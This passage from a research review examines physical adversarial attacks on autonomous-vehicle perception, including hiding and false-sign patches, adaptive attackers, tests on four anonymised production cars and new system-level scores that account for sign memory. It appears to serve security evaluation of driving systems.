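A component-level test would give all four rows the same score because the perception error is identical, but in driving, the safeguards ranged from nearly useless to completely effective.

The learned controller is a neural network that takes over the throttle and steering when its predictions differ too much from OpenPilot's commands. It almost eliminated collisions with the car ahead, but it often steered badly, even with correct sensor data. An evaluation that counted only forward collisions would have missed the steering errors and rated the controller highly.

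Combining safeguards did not always help either. When Chen and colleagues attacked distance and steering together, a simulated driver alone prevented 69.2% of accidents. Adding command limits and emergency braking with its own sensor reduced this to 51.7%. They attribute the drop mainly to emergency braking, which took priority over the driver's actions. In their tests, OpenPilot also crashed in 12 of 120 runs without any attack, ten of them in a scenario where the car ahead braked suddenly. Some accidents in the attacked runs may therefore not have been caused by the attack.

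For STOP signs, *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* shortened the simulated car's braking distance, so that it could detect the sign later and still stop, and added a side camera. The car then stopped for both clean and attacked signs in several CARLA towns. Braking harder is a sensible defence where the road allows it, but the paper reports success against its original attack. An attacker who knew about these changes could design a patch for the shorter distance and the side camera's view.

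Some defences have not been tested during driving. Sahu and colleagues attacked their driving agents in closed loop but tested their defence, which recognises disturbed camera images, only on recordings. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, after training on examples of the same three attacks. They suggested that an alarm could trigger a safe halt, but left this to future work.

Even a perfect score on recordings does not rule out frequent false alarms on the road. The test included 1,780 clean samples. If they were independent, finding no false alarms among them would still be consistent with a true rate of 0.17% per frame. At 20 frames a second, that is one false alarm every 30 seconds, and a car that stopped for each one would be dangerous even with no attacker.

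### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and redesigns the attack to get round it. If a defence is tested only against the old patch, it can appear strong because that patch was made for a different system, just as the simulated car appeared safe before it was tested with SysAdv.

Chen and colleagues used fixed errors, and Sahu and colleagues assumed attackers who did not know about the defence. Wu and colleagues tested a stronger attacker with access to every part of AdROD except the random numbers it draws while driving. On images with digitally added patches, the SysAdv patch, which was made without regard to the defence, succeeded against AdROD-I in 19.5% of cases, and the best adaptive patch succeeded in 25.7%. A second attack, designed to stop the varied detectors from disagreeing, did no better.

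This is useful evidence, but the attacks may have been weak. A patch optimised against ten of the varied detectors instead of two succeeded in only 15% to 18% of cases, fewer than the patch that ignored the defence. Knowing about the defence should never make an attacker less successful, since the attacker can always reuse the old patch, so the optimisation probably failed to find the best pattern. These patches also hid the sign from the undefended detector in only 22% to 33% of images, compared with 73% for the ordinary patch. The 25.7% is therefore better read as a lower bound on what an adaptive attacker can achieve.

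None of the adaptive patches was tested in the driving simulation, and none targeted AdROD-II, which has a more obvious weakness. It switches on only after the tracker loses a sign it was already following, so a patch that hides the sign from the moment it comes into range would not trigger it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, but consider such continuous hiding difficult in practice and suggest periodically running the full set of detectors as a fallback. Wang and colleagues' roadside measurements suggest that the weakness is more serious. Their redesigned FTE patch hid the sign from YOLO v5 in at least 93% of frames beyond 20 metres, so a car at 35 mph might reach the last point where it could brake in time before AdROD-II switched on.

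Other results also suggest that a defence against one attack may not protect against another. In *Off the Rails*, training on altered images made one planner more resistant to physical patches but left it highly vulnerable to digital attacks. *Beyond Crash* (2026) reports a closed-loop attack on the TCP driving agent that remained mostly effective against a standard patch-smoothing defence.

To test a defence properly, an evaluator should let the attacker redesign the patch for the defended car's critical range. The evaluator should then drive the defended and undefended cars past a clean sign, the original patch and the redesigned patch. The clean sign matters as much as the patches, because a defence can cause failures of its own by braking for no reason or slowing the detector. For AdROD, the most informative next experiment would be to test the 25.7% patch, and one that hides the sign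 from the start of the approach, in Wu and colleagues' existing simulation.

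## Testing production vehicles

In most of the earlier tests, researchers could choose the detector, read its output in each frame and change the tracker's settings. With a production car, they can observe only what the car displays or does.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large test on production cars. Several of the researchers had also worked on the 2023 roadside study. Only two earlier studies of printed attacks on signs had included a production car. Each used a single model, which one study did not name, and tried each attack once.

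### Four cars on a parking roof

The test covered traffic sign recognition, a function that reads signs with a windscreen camera and displays them to the driver. At least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States offer it.

The team borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. To protect the makers, they label the cars C1 to C4 and say only that they come from a list of five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson). C2 recognises both STOP and speed limit signs, C1 recognises only STOP signs, and C3 and C4 recognise only speed limit signs.

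Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high because they added up the sales of five brands but tested only four, and assumed that every model of a brand recognizes signs in the same way. The four tested brands account for 19% to 30% of those sales, depending on which brand they did not test, and the four tested models account for less.

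The team chose RP2, SIB and FTE, the three hiding attacks that had already worked on unknown models in physical tests, and rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. On the detectors the attacks were designed for, the rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals or better: 60.5% against the original 63.5% for RP2, 84.5% against 60.5% for SIB, and 98.7% against 98.8% for FTE.

The team made each attack once with YOLO v5 as the substitute model and once with Faster R-CNN, for both a STOP sign and a 25 mph sign. Counting only the signs that each car can recognise, this gave 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, sign and car.

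The tests took place on the empty roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. Each run began about 50 metres from the sign, too far away for the car to detect even a clean one. The driver approached at 5 mph, the roof's speed limit, and repeated each test three times.

An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it. For a STOP sign, the car had to fail to display it at any time before passing it. For a speed limit sign, the car had to fail to display the limit at the moment of passing, because these cars display a new limit only when they are about halfway past the sign. This measure covers all the software up to the display, but it is not the violation rate, and the team did not test whether any car braked.

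### Two attacks that always worked

The cars displayed the clean sign in all 15 baseline runs. Of the 30 attacked combinations, 28 never hid the sign. The other two, RP2 made on Faster R-CNN and SIB made on YOLO v5, hid the STOP sign from C2 in all three runs.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
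| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| Overall | 51.6% | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

FTE's original paper had reported success against a production car, but the rebuilt version failed against all four cars here.

The drop from 51.6% to 6.67% reflects both weaker transfer and a stricter measure. The original papers counted missed frames, while Wang and colleagues counted approaches on which the car did not display the sign in time.

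The overall rate is fairly reliable as an average. If the 30 combinations were a random sample, two successes would imply a true rate between about 1% and 22%. The individual results are much less certain. Each combination was run only three times, so one that always failed could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, and one that always succeeded could have a rate as low as 37%.

Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably give the same results, because the outcomes never varied and each approach gives the car many chances to detect the sign. This is plausible, but three identical outcomes are too few to establish it. They stopped at three runs per sign because testing all 14 signs three times already took over two hours per car, and 30 runs each would have taken at least ten hours, during which the light would have changed.

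An attacker's chance of success also differs from the average, because an attacker can rent the same car model, try several patches and keep one that works. Two of only six patches worked against C2's STOP sign recognition. One of the two cars that recognize STOP signs was therefore vulnerable to a published attack, while none of the three that recognize speed limit signs was.

### How some cars remember a sign

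The team looked for a reason for the many failures and found that some cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, however long that takes. They call this spatial memorisation. An ordinary tracker drops an object after a few seconds without a detection.

To test whether each car kept a sign in memory after it disappeared, the researchers parked the car and showed a sign at the roadside ahead for one or three seconds. They then hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds and drove the car past where the sign had been. If the car had stored a STOP sign, the symbol stayed on the display until the car passed that place. If it had stored a speed limit, the new limit appeared as the car passed.

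C2, C3 and C4 retained the sign in every trial, even after 60 seconds. C1 did not retain it in any trial, but the shortest wait was 20 seconds, so it might retain a sign for five or ten seconds. That would be long enough for most approaches at road speed, since a car at 30 mph covers 50 metres in less than four seconds.

Wang and colleagues describe the design as common in production cars. That is reasonable for speed limit signs, since all three cars that read them had it, but for STOP signs the evidence is one car out of two.

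Memory makes a hiding attack harder, because one good detection early in the approach can defeat it, but makes an appearing attack easier, because a false sign needs to fool the car only once.

### Two scores that include memory

Two new scores, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks, estimate this effect from ordinary detector measurements. Let d be the distance at which the detector normally starts to find a clean sign, v the car's speed, and t the shortest time in which the car can memorise a sign. The car covers v × t metres in that time, so the approach contains

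m = d ÷ (v × t)

stretches of road, each long enough for the car to memorise the sign. A hiding attack has to succeed in every stretch. If the stretches are independent, its chance of success is the product of its chances in all m of them.

Testers usually measure success over fixed distance ranges, such as 5 metres each, which may not match these stretches. With n equal ranges, each range contains m ÷ n stretches. If f₁ to fₙ are the hiding attack's success rates in the ranges, then

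SysHA = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(m/n).

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every stretch. If a₁ to aₙ are its success rates, then

SysAA = 1 − [(1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₙ)]^(m/n).

Suppose the detector can find a sign from 50 metres, the car needs one second to memorise it, and the car travels at 22 mph, or 10 metres a second. The approach then contains five stretches. If an attack succeeds in 80% of frames in each, the scores are

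SysHA = 0.8⁵ = 33%

SysAA = 1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97%.

Both attacks would score 80% in a component-level test. At the system level, hiding can never score higher than appearing if their success rates in each stretch are the same, because hiding has to work in every stretch and appearing only has to work in one. The gap is widest at moderate success rates. With 50% success in each of five stretches, hiding scores 3% and appearing scores 97%.

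The formulas rest on the questionable assumption that the share of missed frames equals the chance that the car fails to memorise the sign. Suppose the detector misses 80% of frames at random, and one second contains 20 frames. If a single detection is enough to memorise the sign, the attack hides it for the whole second only about 1% of the time. If the car needs 20 detections in a row, the attack almost always hides it. Nobody outside the manufacturer knows which rule a car uses, so the formula's 80% is a rough guess between these extremes.

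The scores also depend heavily on t. In the parking test, one second was enough for C2, C3 and C4 to memorise a sign, but the test included no shorter times. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged their scores over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. Within that range, the formula gives the RP2 attack on YOLO v2 at 35 mph a score of about 20% if the car needs a full second and 0.2% if it needs a quarter of a second.

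### How the published attacks score

The team printed the attacks, measured them outdoors at distances of 0 to 30 metres, and calculated the usual average and the new score. The last two columns give averages over six other detectors, including YOLO v8 and DETR.

| Attack and original target | Average on target | SysHA on target | Average on other detectors | SysHA on other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
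| RP2, YOLO v2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB, YOLO v3 | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

All three attacks lose at least 40 percentage points on their own targets. RP2 hid the sign in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and FTE hid it in only 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres. A single rate this low brings the product of the rates across all distance ranges close to zero.

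SysHA also removes much of the baseline problem. The RP2 rates are identical to those in the 2023 roadside study, where the clean sign has an average miss rate of about 50% over these six ranges, not far below RP2's 56.8%. But the clean sign's SysHA is zero, because the detector found it in every frame within 10 metres. A range in which the detector misses every sign, patched or clean, has no effect on SysHA because it multiplies the product by one.

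RP2 and FTE have higher SysHA scores on other detectors than on the ones they were designed for, probably because the scores are averages over six models. A patch that always hides the sign from one model and never from the other five would average 17%. A patch may therefore work almost always on some models and almost never on others, which would fit the pattern in the cars.

The new scores can also change which attack ranks higher. In the white-box test, SIB's hiding attack succeeded in about three times as many frames as its appearing attack. With memory included, the appearing attack scored 87.6% and the hiding attack 45.1%. On other detectors, the appearing attack scored 64.2% and the hiding attack 12.4%.

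A large gain in an attack's frame success can have little effect at the system level. Zhao and colleagues had nested a small pattern inside a larger one so that a false STOP sign would work both nearby and far away. Adding this design to RP2 raised its average frame success by about 22%, but SysAA rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

### Whether memory explains the failures

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason most attacks failed on the cars. They point out that the average SysHA on other detectors, about 13%, is close to the low success rate on the cars. Comparisons between the cars support this idea less.

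| Car and sign | Remembered the sign after 20–60 seconds | Attacks that hid it |
|---|---|---|
| C1, STOP | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2, STOP | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2, 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3, 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4, 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Memory cannot be the whole cause of the cars' resistance. If it were the main protection, C1 should have been the easiest car to fool, but C1 resisted every attack, and the only car that any attack fooled has the memory. The simplest alternative is that most patches did not transfer to the cars' detectors, so the detectors recognised the patched signs about as well as clean ones.

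C1's result doesn't rule out every effect of this kind, though. An attack failed if the car displayed the STOP symbol before passing the sign, and the paper does not specify how long the symbol had to stay on. If a brief appearance was enough, a single correct detection could make an attack on C1 fail, much as it would on a car with memory.

Driving slowly makes this more likely. An approach from 50 metres takes 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than four at 30 mph, so the slower car has about six times as long to detect the sign. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, an attack with 80% success in each stretch would succeed 44% of the time at 30 mph but less than 1% of the time at 5 mph. Some of the 28 failed combinations might therefore have worked at normal speed.

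The slow approach also makes the two successes more impressive, because the patches must have fooled C2's detector almost continuously to hide a sign for 22 seconds in all three runs. If each second is independent, even a true success rate of 37% per run, the lowest consistent with the result, requires about a 96% chance of success in each second.

The researchers could not look inside C2 to find out why it was so vulnerable. They suggest that its maker may have tuned the detector to avoid false alarms, or that new detectors take a long time to reach production cars.

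Maps probably didn't affect the results, because no map would contain a temporary sign on a parking roof. The team also found no evidence that 12 of the 13 brands that offer sign recognition, including all those tested, use anything except the camera to read signs. But a car that uses a map might resist the same patch on a real junction sign.

The car's memory of detected signs could help testers tell whether an attack fails because it transfers poorly or because the detector has repeated chances to recognise the sign. A tester could park C2 at a chosen distance, show it an attacked sign for one second, cover the sign and drive past. If the STOP symbol stays on until the car passes that place, the detector recognised the attacked sign from that distance. Repeating this every 5 metres would give a table of detections by distance for a production car without access to its software.

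### A sign can appear too late to stop

A car may display a STOP sign too late to stop for it. A sign that first appears on the dashboard when the car is 8 metres away counts as a failed attack in this study, but a car at 25 mph needs about 16 metres to react and stop.

The rebuilt SIB attack made YOLO v3 miss the sign in 56.6% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, 82.0% between 10 and 15 metres, 99.2% between 15 and 20 metres, and every frame beyond that. Its SysHA is only 45.1% because the detector often found the sign in the last 15 metres. At 25 mph, those detections come too late, and a car using this detector would probably run the sign. Storing earlier detections in memory cannot help, because there are none to store until the car is too close.

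This calculation also qualifies the earlier finding that the original SIB attack caused no violations in simulation. That test used the original team's images, and the rebuilt version is far stronger at the distances where the car has to decide. Nobody has run the rebuilt version's measurements through the same simulation, which would be useful and take little work.

SysHA would predict stopping better if the product included only the critical range. Wang and colleagues also note that memory should make hiding attacks easier to defend against, because restoring detection of the sign in one stretch is enough. For the car to stop, however, that stretch must lie within the critical range.

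Many production cars only display the signs they recognize to the driver, who can still see the real sign. Some cars, including Teslas, can also react to signs automatically. The missing experiment for those cars is to let one approach an attacked sign at normal speed on a closed road and record where it stops.

### False signs on production cars

Ma and colleagues tested appearing attacks, where memory should help the attacker, on production cars. They printed posters that resemble artwork or advertising and drove two cars from leading brands past them. One car does not recognise STOP signs, so they tested it with a false 5 km/h speed limit instead. They tested the other with a false "Children Crossing" sign. The posters stood either directly ahead of the car or to its side.

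Each car passed the poster ten times in each arrangement while a researcher in the back seat watched the displays. The team drove the car away after each run and made sure its memory was clear, because a remembered sign could count as a new success. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs.

This is far above the 6.67% for hiding attacks and fits the prediction that memory helps false signs. But the two studies used different attacks, signs and cars, so memory may explain only part of the difference. The newer posters also transfer unusually well. In digital tests on eight detectors, they succeeded in 82.7% of cases on average, compared with 17.0% for SIB's appearing attack.

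Some of the posters may also look too much like real signs. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the team's images contained a real sign of the target type, compared with 90% for genuine signs. An evaluator should include a control poster with similar colours and shapes but no computed pattern, to test whether the cars detect a sign in anything that looks roughly like one.

Ma and colleagues also suggest that memory could raise the false STOP sign's success at night from 47.8% of frames to 100% at the system level. They did not test this on the cars, which they drove on a sunny afternoon. The measured outcome was again whether a sign was displayed, so the 97% does not show how often a car would slow down.

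A third kind of attack makes the car misclassify one sign as another. Wang and colleagues did not test it, but they explain that its result would depend on how the memory works. If the car keeps the first sign it detects, the attack has to work at long range. If later detections replace earlier ones, an attack that produces a false speed limit has to work at close range, because the limit takes effect as the car passes the sign.

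### Scale models and road cars

Papers often call an experiment a "physical" or "real-vehicle" test when the vehicle only carries the camera or is the object to be detected. Neither setup shows how a car responds to an attack.

*Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) tested a printed camouflage pattern on a full-size Audi. The researchers photographed the car with six cameras from different angles and distances, collecting 150 samples each of the normal paint, an older pattern and the new one. The normal paint is a useful baseline, but the experiment measured only detection. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested a similar camouflage on a 1:18 model car and reports success rates of 66% to 73%, depending on the detector family.

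From a car moving at about 7 km/h, Cao and colleagues filmed a pedestrian holding their patch. Their control was sound, because the detector found the pedestrian with high confidence when the pedestrian held a blank sheet of paper instead. But the car did not respond to the detector's output.

The tests that measured movement mostly used small vehicles. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, two small research vehicles followed a track at 1 to 2 metres a second. A projector added false lane lines to the road five seconds into each run, which strongly changed the steering. The other attacks were digital and required the attacker to have already broken into the vehicle's software. A car travelling at 2 metres a second and braking at 6.0 m/s² can stop in about a third of a metre, so tests at this scale provide little evidence about a road car's braking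 distance.

| Test | Vehicle | Attack | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Four production cars | Printed hiding patches | Displayed sign |
| Ma and colleagues | Two production cars | Printed false signs | Displayed sign |
| Wu and colleagues | Vehicle carrying a camera | Printed hiding patch | Detector output |
| Cao and colleagues | Road car carrying a phone | Printed patch on a pedestrian | Detector output |
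| *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* | Full-size car as the target | Printed camouflage | Detector output |
| *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* | 1:18 model as the target | Printed camouflage | Detector output |
| *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* | Small research vehicles | Projected lines and digital attacks | Steering |
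| *RACF* | Small car | Patch added by software | Braking |

The last test, in *RACF*, comes closest to the STOP-sign question, but its patch was never printed. The paper reports ten runs per setting, with two stops in each, and counts a stop only if the car met a 0.60-metre braking limit. None of the eight tests combines a printed hiding patch, a full-size car and a measurement of whether the car stops.

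The platform built by Liu and colleagues could help fill this gap. They say it works with two laboratory vehicles and several commercial cars, including models from Tesla, Xiaomi and XPeng, and can record driver takeovers. Takeovers are a sensible additional measure for cars that need a supervising driver, although a driver who expects an attack will probably react sooner than an ordinary driver. The published description includes no attack results.

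### What the manufacturers did

Wang and colleagues reported their results, including the two attacks that fooled C2, to the makers of all four cars. They agreed with the companies to keep the brands and models anonymous. They do not report a fix, a recall or any action by a regulator. Ma and colleagues also withheld their cars' brands because of vulnerability disclosure.

Anonymity protects drivers while a maker works on a fix, but it also prevents other researchers from checking whether C2 is still vulnerable. A software update could remove the weakness or introduce a new one. Researchers testing a production car should therefore record its software version as well as its model and year, even if they wait to publish them.
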